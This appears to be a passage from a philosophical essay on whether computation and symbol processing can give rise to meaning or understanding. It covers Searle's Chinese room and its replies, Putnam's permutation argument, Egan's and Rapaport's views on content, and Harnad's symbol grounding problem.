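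- Choosing the system's boundary, the variables to describe it with and the ways to interfere with it. A neuroscientist might describe neurons by how often they fire or by the voltage across their membranes. People make this choice too, but experiments can show that it was a bad one.
- Choosing the level of detail. Ma and Kanai think that once the variables and interventions are in place, the system's own responses can determine this, given a suitable mathematical criterion.

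Shagrir's device shows how such a criterion could work. One candidate is effective information, which measures how much information a system's present state gives about its next one when we set every possible present state equally often. For a device without noise, this is the entropy of its outputs. Described as an AND gate, the device has four combinations of inputs, one of which gives 1, so the entropy is 0.81 bits. It is the same for OR, where three combinations give 1. If we distinguish all three levels, there are nine combinations, of which one gives high, one gives low and seven give middle, and the entropy is 0.99 bits. By this criterion, the three-level description is therefore better than the other two, whatever names we give the levels, but AND and OR are tied.

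Ma and Kanai then set two conditions that a computational property must meet to belong to the system itself. First, the property must not change when we rename the system's variables. A triangle's angles stay the same if we swap the x and y axes, but which side of a coin wins depends on what the gamblers agreed.

The second condition is that the system's parts must affect one another, and that we can detect this by interfering with them. Ma and Kanai's example is a Hopfield network, a set of simple connected units that settles into one of several stored patterns. If we change one unit slightly, the others pull it back, but if the change is large enough, the whole network moves to a different pattern. Neither a recording nor a table that only lists the right output for each input has this structure. The metal strip in a thermostat responds reliably to heat but fails the condition because it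 has only one variable.

These conditions are meant to exclude properties that exist only in someone's description, not to detect minds. The Hopfield network meets both, but Ma and Kanai don't consider it a plausible candidate for consciousness.

Lerchner could answer that choosing variables is just another way of choosing an alphabet. Ma and Kanai reply that a choice of variables, unlike a label, can be wrong about a system. The dispute seems to me to depend on this difference, and the three-level device supports Ma and Kanai.

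We can't make 7 volts a good threshold for the device just by deciding to treat it as one, because two inputs of 8 volts can give an output of either 6 or 9 volts. With that threshold, the same inputs would sometimes produce a 0 and sometimes a 1, so the device would follow no rule.

The reply has limits, which Ma and Kanai mostly acknowledge. The thresholds of 2.5 and 5 volts both give reliable rules, so experiments rule out many descriptions but leave more than one. Theorists also choose the criterion for the level of detail, and different criteria may favour different levels. This is a problem for a theory of consciousness, because whether someone is in pain presumably doesn't depend on which criterion a theorist prefers. It matters little for computation, since a device can carry out several computations at once.

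Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner on different grounds. They argue that if two physically different machines carry out the same computation, that computation must be an abstract type that both belong to, and a mapmaker must identify which machines belong. But "pump" is also an abstract type, covering hearts and bicycle pumps. Hearts moved blood long before anyone formed the concept, and Searle himself counts pumping as something hearts do intrinsically.

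Bishop and Nasuto answer that a computational description requires more choices than a functional one, because somebody has to decide what counts as a state, an input and an output, and evolution doesn't decide this for us. The three-level device shows they are right that these choices are needed, but it doesn't follow that the choices create what they describe. The gate's response to voltages, unlike a banknote's value, would stay the same if everyone forgot what the gate was for.

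Someone can still reserve the word "computation" for symbols that people have given a meaning. The gate then computes nothing without its users. But a functionalist can restate the theory in terms of the causal organization that remains, and Ma and Kanai don't mind if readers treat this as a separate position.

### Does the mapmaker have to be conscious?

Even if computation required an interpreter, Lerchner would still need the fourth step, the claim that the interpreter must be conscious. Lerchner supports it by arguing that a grouping without any experience behind it isn't a genuine concept. Someone who thinks that having a concept of red is just being able to recognize red things and reason about them will reject that.

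Treating different physical states as the same symbol doesn't seem to require concepts either. When a cell builds a protein, it reads genetic material in groups of three chemical letters, and six different groups all make it add the same amino acid, leucine. The cell's machinery treats the six as interchangeable, although no engineer set the rule and the cell presumably has no experience. Lerchner could classify this as discretization, on the grounds that the groups don't mean anything to the cell. But then alphabetization consists of giving states a meaning, and the argument has to show that only a conscious being can do that, which steps 1 to 3 don't show.

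Lerchner's description of the mapmaker makes the difficulty worse. The mapmaker is the whole organism, not a little reader inside the brain, and its metabolism sorts a continuous environment into distinct states without deliberately choosing where to divide it. A bacterium that swims towards food seems to fit this description, so either bacteria are conscious or metabolism can do the sorting without consciousness. Bishop and Nasuto lean towards the first option because they regard consciousness as an intrinsic property of living organization. That position is consistent but is a substantial theory of consciousness, and Lerchner set out to reach the conclusion without one.

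The order in step 5 is also open to question. People had to be conscious before they could describe anything as a computation, but they also had to digest food before they could describe digestion, and digestion was going on long before anyone described it. Lerchner would object that digestion, unlike computation, goes on whether or not anyone describes it. But this objection relies on steps 2 and 3, which establish only that the labels depend on us.

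Lerchner also argues that meaning and pain don't cause anything in a chip. A logic gate switches because a voltage has crossed a threshold, and it would do the same if the symbols referred to nothing. This is true, but a neuron also fires because the voltage across its membrane has crossed a threshold. If that rules out meaning and pain as causes in a chip, it seems to rule them out in a brain too. Lerchner's answer is that in a brain the experience is itself part of the physical process. A functionalist can say the same of a chip, and we can't settle which of them is right by asking who assigns the 0s and 1s.

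## What are the symbols in a program about?

Suppose that a chip really does compute a certain function, whatever labels anyone gives its voltages. That still doesn't tell us what its symbols stand for. A farmer who expects every ewe to have one lamb might double the number of ewes to predict the size of the flock in spring. A charity might double a donation in cents because a sponsor has promised to match it. Both could use the same program:

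total := n + n

Computer scientists have two standard ways of giving such a program a meaning. Operational semantics describes the steps the program causes. If the memory holds 20 under the name n, the machine looks up n twice, which turns n + n into 20 + 20. It then adds them and stores 40 under the name "total".

Denotational semantics instead assigns the program a mathematical function, built from what the program's parts denote. The expression n denotes the number the memory holds under that name, and A + B denotes the sum of what A and B denote. So n + n denotes twice the stored number, and the program denotes the function that takes any memory to one where "total" holds that result.

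Another program might compute the same function, from n to 2n, through different steps. It could write the number in binary and add a 0 at the end, so that 10100 (twenty) becomes 101000 (forty). Neither kind of semantics involves ewes or cents. The farmer and the charity could swap copies of the program, and the steps and the function would stay the same.

This is true of larger programs too. *On the Relation of Computing to the World* (Rapaport, 2015) discusses an example that Jerry Fodor took from the philosopher Georges Rey. One computer simulates the Six Day War and another simulates a game of chess, yet both go through exactly the same internal steps.

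The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argues in *Linguistic and Computational Semantics* (1982) that a full account of an expression needs two relations. The expression's procedural consequence is what happens in the machine when it processes the expression, and its declarative import is what the expression stands for. Smith gives the example of an instruction that sets a variable to 2 and then adds 1 to it. The machine returns the numeral "3" and leaves the variable changed, but the expression stands for the number three. In a finance program, a term stands for a record in memory, which in turn stands for a customer or the customer's money. The usual semantics of programming languages covers only the relation between the term and the record.

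### How form can respect meaning

Fodor thought that minds have the same limitation if they are computers. In a 1980 essay that Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design* (1981), he proposes the formality condition, which says that mental processes respond only to the form of mental representations, not to their truth, reference or any other part of their meaning. Two thoughts can then differ in content only if they also differ in form. Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta but doesn't want to marry his mother, although they are the same woman. On Fodor's account, he represents her in two different forms, which lead him to behave differently.

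Fodor imagines a machine that answers baseball questions. When asked which National League pitcher has had the most wins since Dizzy Dean, it types that Robin Roberts won 28. The programmer can take this to be about Roberts, but that interpretation has no effect on the machine's computations. Terry Winograd wrote a real program that discussed and rearranged a set of toy blocks. The blocks did not exist, but the program had the data it would have had if they did. Everything it "believed" about them was false, but this made no difference to how it ran.

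One consequence is that there can be a psychology of belief but not of knowledge. Knowledge requires truth, and truth isn't a formal property. If Fodor is right, we couldn't tell whether somebody knows something by examining only the computations in their head.

Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, uses an idea from logic to explain how a machine restricted to form can get things right. Some formal rules preserve truth, which means that they produce only true statements when applied to true statements. With such rules, if one takes care of the syntax, "the semantics will take care of itself." For example, a rule might allow a machine to go from "n − 5 = 15" to "n = 15 + 5" by moving the marks around. If the first equation is true of a farmer's flock, so is the second, and the machine doesn't need any access to the flock.

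But which semantics? Haugeland imagines finding a machine that prints strings of the ten digits and five arithmetical signs. They look like gibberish, but perhaps they are in code. There are 15! ways to match the fifteen marks with their fifteen usual meanings, or about 1.3 trillion. Here are three of the strings, with two of the possible readings:

| Printed string | One reading | Another reading |
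|---|---|---|
| =5=1÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 71÷92× | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| +1−5940 | 5 = 6 ÷ 3 × 4 | 5 = 4 + 7 − 6 |

The marks themselves give us no reason to prefer either reading, but the second makes every string true and lets us predict what the machine will print. If a new string begins "7401", the second reading gives "9 − 6 =", so the next mark should be "×", which stands for three. Haugeland concludes that this reading is really connected to the machine's output, and that readings which constantly yield falsehoods don't make sense of that output at all.

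This is a good way to break a code, and it makes the choice of reading much less arbitrary than it first appears. But all 1.3 trillion candidates were readings in arithmetic, so we can't tell from even the best one whether the machine is counting sheep or cents, because 1 + 1 = 2 is true of both.

### Mathematical content and everyday content

The philosopher Frances Egan thinks the science of the mind is in much the same position. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, she distinguishes the mathematical content of a computation from its cognitive content. A state's mathematical content is the number, vector or other mathematical object it represents as an input or output of the function being computed. Its cognitive content is what theorists take it to represent in the world, such as the edge of a table.

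One of Egan's examples is a theory of how people reach for things. In this theory, the brain works out the positions of the hand and the target, and subtracts the first from the second. If the target is at (5, 7) and the hand at (2, 3), the hand has to move by (3, 4). A sailor could do the same subtraction with the positions of a buried treasure and a ship, both measured from the home port. For Egan, the theory proper consists of the mathematical function, the mechanism that computes it and some general facts about the surroundings. Talk of hands and targets is a "gloss" that connects the theory with the ability it is meant to explain.

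Egan imagines a visual mechanism whose states correlate with the edges of objects to show how much the gloss depends on us. On another planet, where light behaves differently, a physically identical mechanism has states that correlate with shadows and help the animals there see. We would naturally say that the first mechanism represents edges and the second shadows. But a textbook for both planets might say that both represent "edgedows", a category covering edges and shadows. In Egan's story, the textbook sells badly because readers on Earth want to know how they see edges. In Egan's view, such interests help to determine the content, since no physical relation settles which description is right.

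Error is also part of the gloss. If a shadow in dim light puts our own mechanism into its "edge" state, the mechanism has still computed its usual function correctly. The state is an error only relative to the task of seeing what is there.

*Troubles with mathematical contents* objects that mathematical contents don't meet the usual requirements for a theory of content, including that content should be determinate. Rapaport takes an example from the philosopher Michael Rescorla that suggests how content could fail to be determinate. Given the numerals 115 and 20, a program for finding greatest common divisors prints 5. This is correct in base ten. In base thirteen, the same numerals stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1. So we can't tell from the marks alone which numbers they represent. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir points out another risk for the theory.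 If everyday content is a gloss and helps determine what a system computes, then the computation is partly a gloss as well.

I find a different problem more worrying. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of a later book, Egan says that mental states have meaning and can be accurate only relative to a gloss. But theorists produce glosses by thinking, and their thoughts are mental states too. If those thoughts also need a gloss, it is hard to see where the first gloss gets its meaning. Egan does say that computational theories should explain how thoughts can be about things without assuming at the start that they are. That is a reasonable aim, but we still need the explanation.

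### Could the relations inside a system be enough?

William Rapaport thinks the explanation may lie entirely inside the system. *Syntactic Semantics*, his summary of the theory, starts from the usual picture, in which semantics relates two separate domains, symbols and the things they mean. But suppose a system represents both domains internally, with one set of states for words and another for things. We can then treat the two sets as a single, larger set of symbols. Relations among symbols in the same set are syntax, so the relation between a word and its meaning becomes syntactic, and a computer can handle it.

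Rapaport (2018) defends the theory using the case of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and learned language through touch. Her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. Some neurons fired in response to the spelling and others in response to the water. On this account, Keller's breakthrough was to connect these two sets of neural firings, both of which were already inside her head.

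The strongest argument for the theory is that people don't seem to have any other way of learning what words mean. We can compare the word "water" with water only by seeing, feeling or otherwise representing water. Rapaport also responds to the worry that explaining symbols by other symbols leads to an endless regress. We often understand one domain through another, as when we learn French through English. But eventually we have to understand some domain in its own terms, by knowing how its parts relate to one another. He argues that this basic kind of understanding is syntactic.

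But many different things can stand in the same relations. Suppose a computer stores three statements: T(a, b), T(b, c) and T(a, c). They could mean that Ann is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Carl and Ann is taller than Carl. They could equally be about the lengths of three rivers.

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam showed that the problem remains even if we know which objects the statements are about. Let a now stand for Ben, b for Carl and c for Ann. If T still means "is taller than", the second statement becomes false, since Carl isn't taller than Ann. But we can also change what T means. We can pair Ben with Ann, Carl with Ben and Ann with Carl, and let T hold between two people when the first one's partner is taller than the second one's. T(a, b) is then true because Ben's partner, Ann, is taller than Carl's partner, Ben. The other two statements are also true.

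This works for any number of objects and statements. Let π be a permutation, a rule that swaps the objects around. We make two changes:

- A name that stood for x now stands for π(x).
- A relation that held between x and y now holds between π(x) and π(y).

Every statement is then true under the new interpretation exactly when it was true under the old one. Storing more facts doesn't help, because we can reinterpret those in the same way.

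Rapaport's theory cannot avoid this problem as long as it relies only on internal relations. The state that represents water in Keller's brain is another symbol in the system. We can reinterpret both that state and the word "water" as standing for sand without changing the link between them.

Rapaport could answer that this doesn't matter. He holds that explaining cognition doesn't require an outside view of what the symbols refer to, and a person's thoughts would indeed run the same way under either interpretation. This may be enough for some kinds of understanding, but not for knowledge, because someone who knows that Ann is taller than Ben must have a belief about Ann and Ben, not about rivers.

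### What causes add

An obvious reply to Putnam is that something caused the computer to store its statements. If a camera measured Ann and Ben, their heights caused the computer to store T(a, b). Under the scrambled interpretation, the same statement is about Ben and Carl, whose heights as a pair didn't cause it. Haugeland similarly argues that if a system has sensors and a certain token appears whenever a rabbit runs past, it would be perverse to read the token as a report of a flaming giraffe. Fodor also suspects that his own thoughts are about Robin Roberts because of how he and Roberts are causally situated in the world.

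Putnam objected that a theory of causes is only more theory, and that we can reinterpret the word "cause" along with all the others. David Lewis answered in 1984 that this misunderstands the proposal, because the causal connection itself, not a statement about it, narrows the choice of interpretations. This seems right to me. If a heater's wire runs to a thermometer in the bedroom, the heater responds to the bedroom's temperature, however anyone interprets the word "cause".

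But causal links don't narrow the choice to one. Ann's height affects the light, the light affects the camera, and the camera affects the memory, so the stored statement could be about her height, the light or the camera. Numbers raise another difficulty because they don't cause anything. When forty sheep pass a counter at a gate, the sheep set it off, not the number forty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists mathematical relations among the general problems for causal theories.

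Still, if the reply is even partly right, the permutation argument gives less support than it seems to for the view that meaning needs a mind. It shows that internal relations aren't enough, but what's missing could be a physical connection to the world, such as a wire, rather than an interpreter. The argument also applies to neurons as much as to chips, so anyone who thinks minds escape it has to say what minds have besides relations among neurons.

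### Reckoning and judgement

In his later work *Reckoning and Judgment*, Smith uses "reckoning" for the kind of calculation that computers excel at, and "judgment" for deliberate, dispassionate thought that suits the situation and rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who knew Smith for thirty years, quotes his demand that a system be "committed to the world as world" in her tribute, *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. Such a system has to distinguish how things are from how it represents them, and the difference has to matter to it. Smith thought that nothing matters to the computers we build.

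Suppose the counter at the farmer's gate shows 40 after 41 sheep have gone through. A farmer who notices the extra sheep will correct the count, because it is supposed to match the number of sheep. A program that doubles 40 will predict the wrong flock size. The program has a causal link to the sheep, so the count may well be about them. But nothing in the program treats the actual number of sheep as the standard for whether the count is right, so in Smith's sense the program doesn't know what it is talking about.

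Engineers could add a second sensor and have the machine recount whenever the two disagree. Smith would presumably answer that the machine is still only reckoning, and that the error matters only to the farmer. But then we need to know what it would take for an error to matter to a machine. If threatening survival is enough, errors might also matter to a bacterium that depends on finding food.

Smith wanted more than this. In another passage Mitchell quotes, he says that no understander, human or artificial, can take something to be an object without also taking itself to be a knower. A sheepdog that goes back for a missing ewe seems to care whether the flock is complete, but it probably doesn't think of itself as a knower. If the dog nevertheless knows a sheep is missing, Smith has described something more demanding than knowledge.

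## Does the Chinese room show that processing symbols is not understanding?

A machine that could discuss the flock in fluent English might have a better claim to know something about sheep than a counter at a gate does. By the late 1970s, some researchers thought they had programs of roughly this kind. Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people who hear it will say he didn't. Schank's programs could give the same sort of answer because they stored a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants.

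Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, attacked strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand it. He did not object to weak AI, the use of such programs as tools for studying the mind. He tested the strong AI claim by imagining himself doing the computer's job.

### In the room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing. The second and third batches come with rules in English for matching the new symbols to the earlier ones by shape alone, and the third batch's rules also tell him which symbols to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, the rules a program, and the symbols he hands back answers. They also give him stories in English and questions about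 them, which he answers in the ordinary way.

With practice, he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. They look as good as his English answers, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. Since he has done everything the computer does, Searle concludes that the computer doesn't understand its stories either, in any language.

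The room processes information in the physical sense. Suppose that the hamburger gets eaten in half of the stories, and that the answers are always right. Each answer to "Did he eat it?" then carries one bit about the story. By Dretske's definition, a "no" carries the information that the hamburger wasn't eaten. Yet Searle, who performs every step, doesn't know that there is a hamburger in the story and has no beliefs about it, true or false.

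Dretske could accept this, because he thinks knowledge requires belief as well as information, and the man in the room has no belief about the hamburger. The room is a counterexample only to the idea that processing information is enough for knowledge, and only if nothing else in the room has such a belief.

Searle goes further and says that the information is "solely in the eyes of the programmers and the interpreters". This is too strong if information includes correlation, since the answers would match the stories even if no one outside were there to interpret them. But he also poses a dilemma that doesn't depend on this claim. If "processing information" implies that the processor's states are about something, we can't assume that computers do it. If it doesn't imply this, computers do it, but so do stomachs and hurricanes. Either way, we can't conclude that a computer understands just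 because brains and computers both process information.

### The argument in steps

In 1984 Searle turned the example into a general argument. In outline, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports it, the steps are:

1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Minds have contents, so they have semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor is enough to produce it.
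4. Therefore, programs by themselves neither amount to minds nor are enough to produce them.

The room is Searle's evidence for step 3. His conclusion doesn't rule out thinking machines, since he considers people to be such machines and allows that Martians made of different stuff might think too. He denies only that anything could think solely because it runs the right program. He says brains have causal powers that produce understanding, and that a program doesn't guarantee those powers.

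### Could something other than the man understand?

According to the systems reply, Searle is wrong to focus on the man, because it is the whole system that understands Chinese. The man is only one component, like the processor in a computer. The system also includes the rule book, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Müller (2015) points out in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* that the man's not understanding Chinese doesn't imply that the system doesn't.

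Searle responds by imagining that the man memorizes the rules and the symbols, does all the calculations in his head and walks out of the room. The man still doesn't know which Chinese word means "hamburger". Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, because the whole system is now inside the man.

A person who has memorized the rules can contain everything that carries out the program, give perfect answers in Chinese and still be unable to say in English what the conversation was about. So if running the program creates understanding, the person running it doesn't automatically gain that understanding. Defenders of the systems reply also can't say that the man in the room failed to understand only because the rule book was separate from him.

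Having the man memorize the rules doesn't prove that nothing in him understands Chinese. Searle first inferred that the room doesn't understand because the man, who is part of it, doesn't. Once the man has memorized the rules, the system is part of him, and Searle infers that it doesn't understand because the man doesn't. Neither inference, from part to whole or from whole to part, is valid in general. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example of catching a cricket ball, where parts of the catcher's brain may solve equations that the catcher couldn't.

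If something other than the man understands Chinese, what is it? Suppose people ask him in Chinese how tall he is, what he had for breakfast and what he thinks of Mao. The philosopher David Cole points out that the answers will depend on memories and opinions that the program supplies, not on the man's own. If the program also answered questions in Korean, it might answer as someone with a different past who denies knowing Chinese.

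According to the virtual-mind reply, which Cole defends, running the program may create a mind that is neither Searle nor the system as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a video game with one clever character and one stupid one, where the console running the game can't be both clever and stupid.

In his 1980 paper, Searle answers a similar suggestion, that the man contains one subsystem for English and another for Chinese. He says that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that the only reason to believe the second subsystem understands Chinese is that it gives the right answers, and that the dispute is about whether right answers are enough to show understanding.

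The first part of this answer assumes what Searle needs to prove. It describes what he knows while he runs the program, but his critics suggested that something else might know more. The second part is fairer, because his critics haven't shown that a second understander exists. A character in a game can have a personality without having thoughts. But Searle set out to prove that running a program isn't enough for understanding, so he has to rule out the second understander, and memorizing the rules doesn't do that.

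Carrying out a program can produce an ability that we wouldn't credit to the person who carries it out. In the 1940s Alan Turing wrote a chess program for a person to carry out by hand, and that person didn't need to know that the game was chess. If someone memorized the program and used it to beat a good player, we might hesitate to say that this person knew how to play chess, but something would have won a game of chess. Understanding a story may take more than giving the right answers, though, while playing chess may take little more than making the right moves.

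### Cameras and water pipes

According to the robot reply, the room doesn't understand Chinese because it is isolated from the world. A computer in a robot's body, with a camera and arms, could learn what hamburgers are by seeing and handling them. Searle first responds that this concedes his main point, that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagines himself in the robot's head. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing. Müller (2005) agrees in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision* that the camera's signals would be "just more Chinese" to the man inside the robot.

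However, Searle is only the man inside the robot, not the robot itself. If someone asks the robot in Chinese what it sees, it might describe a friend across the street, but if someone phones Searle and asks him in English, he will describe the walls of his room. Nor would we hold Searle responsible if the robot damaged a city. The best rejoinder seems to be Fodor's from 1980. Searle has shown that one kind of link to the world, which runs through a man who doesn't know what he is doing, fails to give the symbols a meaning. It doesn't follow that every link would fail, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew which links were the right ones.

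The philosopher Tim Crane suggests that the man who memorized the rules would soon work out what the symbols meant if he lived among Chinese speakers. That is plausible, but he would be using a mind he already had, so his success wouldn't show that a robot could do the same.

Müller adds that the man at least understands the English instructions, whereas a computer just carries out the operations mechanically. This is true, but it weakens the comparison. We are confident that the man doesn't understand Chinese because we can imagine being him. If there is no one inside a computer reading the instructions, there is no one whose ignorance we can imagine in this way.

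The brain-simulator reply changes the program instead, so that it reproduces every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the story. In response, Searle imagines giving the man a set of water pipes, with a connection for each synapse, and instructions for which valves to turn. The right answers come out, but Searle thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the plumbing understands them. He argues that, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

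As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Searle's case now depends on the intuition that plumbing can't understand anything, as well as on what he himself would understand. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland reply that no neuron in a brain understands English either, although the whole brain does.

The comparison with rain doesn't settle much, because some simulations do have the property they simulate. A simulated calculator, for example, really gives you the sum. Chalmers's test is whether the property depends only on how a system's parts are organized to affect one another. Adding seems to pass this test, but being wet doesn't. The two sides disagree about whether understanding passes, and the example of the pipes doesn't show which side is right.

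The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described a harder case for Searle, in which surgeons replace someone's brain cells one at a time with programmed chips. Each chip responds to its neighbours exactly as the old cell did, so the patient goes on talking as before. If the chips lack the causal powers Searle has in mind, the patient must at some point stop meaning anything by the words. Searle could accept this, but it is hard to say when it would happen or whether the patient would notice.

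### How do we know that anyone understands?

We judge that other people understand Chinese from what they say and do. According to the other-minds reply, we should judge that a computer understands Chinese if it passes the same tests. Searle answers that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He argues that we can't be attributing only computation and the right output, since both can exist without understanding. But his example of this is the room itself, so his answer won't persuade anyone who thinks that something in the room does understand.

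The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises an evolutionary problem. Natural selection acts on how creatures behave. If a creature without understanding could behave exactly like one with it, selection couldn't favour the one that understands, and it would be puzzling that understanding evolved.

Searle could answer that selection acts only on mechanisms that actually arise. Perhaps our ancestors' brains produced useful talk about food through understanding, and no rival mechanism arose. Selection would then have favoured those brains, even if an engineer could later produce the same talk another way.

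### Is the room just too slow?

Suppose a program takes a hundred billion steps to answer a question. Working nonstop at one step a second, Searle would need more than 3,000 years. Several critics think our intuition about the room comes from imagining the computation at this pace, or from imagining a much simpler program than fluent conversation would require.

The Churchlands compare Searle with someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The moving magnet does produce such waves, but their frequency is far too low to be visible. In the same way, we might fail to recognize understanding in the Chinese room because it happens so slowly.

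This is a reason to distrust the intuition, but not evidence that the room understands. Physicists have a theory that explains what visible light is and why the magnet doesn't produce any, but nobody has an equally good theory of understanding.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that takes too long to work out what is happening around it won't survive. Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, thinks that even an extremely slow system could think. Maudlin's view seems more plausible when applied to understanding, because if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

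The Chinese room by itself doesn't prove that processing symbols isn't understanding. Even if the man doesn't understand Chinese, it doesn't follow that the system doesn't, and our intuitions about such a strange system may be wrong. Müller thinks the main argument is instead that manipulating syntax isn't enough for a system to acquire meaning, and that a computer does nothing else.

Putnam's permutation argument, which also applies to the Chinese symbols, supports the premise that syntax isn't enough, and does so better than the room. The rules for handling the symbols would work just as well if the symbol for hamburgers stood for something else and we reinterpreted the other symbols to match. This argument doesn't depend on what a man in a room would notice or how fast he works.

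### Is a running program only syntax?

The premise that programs are purely syntactic is true of a program as a list of instructions. But a list of instructions does nothing by itself. Dennett points out that a program lying on a shelf can't even add. Chalmers makes a similar point with a parody:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Syntax isn't enough for crumbliness.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. Therefore, carrying out a recipe isn't enough to make a cake.

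The parody goes wrong by drawing a conclusion about the process of carrying out a recipe from a fact about the recipe itself. Searle's critics think he makes the same mistake about programs. A running program is a physical process, in which some voltages cause others. We can describe it by the form of its symbols, but that doesn't show that it has no other properties. As the philosopher Georges Rey argues, the symbols may well have a meaning even though the program specifies them without mentioning what they mean.

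Searle has a good answer to the parody. A program, unlike a recipe, doesn't specify any materials. Nobody can make a cake by following a recipe with sand, but Searle mentions a design for a computer made of toilet paper and small stones. He argues that a program can't guarantee any causal power that some of the machines running it would lack.

All those machines still share a power, because in each of them the parts affect one another in the pattern the program specifies. The issue is whether this pattern is enough for meaning.

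Processing symbols doesn't seem to be enough to determine what they stand for, since the farmer and the charity could run the same program. Searle may therefore be right that no program is enough for a mind by itself. But patterns of brain activity have the same limitation, and we don't conclude that brains can't understand. We look for what else gives brain states their meaning, such as causal links to sheep or a history of learning about them.

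A computer might have such links or history too. Searle thinks it lacks something biological, and he compares understanding to lactation and photosynthesis. He later tied meaning more closely to consciousness. He could be right about what is missing, but neither the room nor the premise about syntax shows that he is.

### What philosophers think

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 1,030 academic philosophers answered the question "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?" (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*). Of these, 67% accepted or leaned towards "doesn't understand", 18% accepted or leaned towards "understands", and 15% gave some other answer.

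The wording doesn't specify whether the man, the whole room or a virtual mind is supposed to understand. Nearly everyone agrees that the man doesn't. Supporters of the robot reply think that the whole room doesn't either, but they reject Searle's view that a computer with sensors and a body still wouldn't understand. They could all have chosen "doesn't understand", so the 67% who did may include many people who disagree with Searle about whether computers can understand.

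In the same survey, 35% of respondents said intentionality is based on causal or teleological relations, the most popular answer, while 13% chose conscious experience. On a causal or teleological account, a machine with the right connections or the right history could have thoughts about hamburgers, even if a man with a rule book doesn't have them.

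## Can contact with the world give symbols a meaning of their own?

If the right connections could give a machine thoughts about hamburgers, we need to know which connections those are and how a machine could get them. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad addressed both questions in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990).

Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary would look up a sign and find other signs, which are defined by still more signs. Harnad considers this difficult but perhaps possible for someone learning Chinese as a second language, because people who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar. But they already know a language and a good deal about the world. He considers it impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language. A computer that has only symbols and rules is in the same position as the first-language learner. The symbol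 grounding problem is how its symbols could get their meaning from something other than more symbols, so that the meaning belongs to the system and doesn't depend on the people who read its output.

Some ordinary words show why definitions can't be enough. In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kennington (2026) describes asking university students what "red" means. Some answer that it is a colour, which only gives its category. Others mention wavelengths, but children don't need to know about those to learn the word. They learn it by seeing things that people call red.

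Harnad thinks that attaching a camera to a computer would fall far short of giving its symbols a meaning of their own, because the hard part is picking out the things that the symbols refer to, and a camera doesn't do that.

### From horses to zebras

Harnad's own solution has four steps:

1. The system forms sensory likenesses, which he calls iconic representations. For horses, these are internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina. By laying one copy over another, the system can tell how much two sights differ.
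2. It develops category detectors. Likenesses aren't enough for recognizing a horse, because there are far too many of them and they shade into those of mules and donkeys. A detector keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from whatever one might confuse with them. Some detectors may be innate, but the system has to learn most of them. Harnad suggests using a neural network that adjusts itself when it gets a name wrong.
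3. It attaches a name, such as "horse", to whatever the detector picks out.
4. It combines names to make new ones. If "horse" and "stripes" both have detectors, "zebra" can simply mean "horse with stripes".

Someone who had seen horses and stripes but never a zebra could recognize one at first sight from the description "a horse with stripes". Harnad thinks the rest of language can get its meaning in the same way, so a dictionary becomes useful once we have learned enough of its words by other means.

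This may not work for every word. *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (Steels, 2008) gives "serendipity" and "holy water" as examples of expressions that perception will never ground. Holy water looks like any other water. We could describe it as water that a priest has blessed, but then we have to explain what makes somebody a priest.

Harnad thinks meaning requires more than the first three steps. A likeness of a horse no more means a horse than a photograph does, and a name that the system only produces in front of horses is just a label. The names must also combine into descriptions, and the system must be able to distinguish, identify and describe the things its symbols are supposed to refer to. If it can do all this, Harnad says, its behaviour fixes what the symbols mean.

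This gives another answer to Putnam's permutation argument. There are few ways to reinterpret the symbols of a system that says "horse" when it meets horses and can also find a zebra from a description.

### Who supplies the categories?

Taddeo and Floridi (2005), in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, review eight proposed solutions, including Harnad's, and reject all of them. They use a test called the zero semantical commitment condition, which has three parts:

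- The system must not start with any meanings already installed.
- It must not receive meanings from somebody outside who already has them.
- It may have other resources, such as sensors and learning procedures, provided that these don't already involve meaning.

A robot does not pass the test if an engineer gives it a table that pairs the word "horse" with pictures of horses, because the robot would then have only the engineer's meanings.

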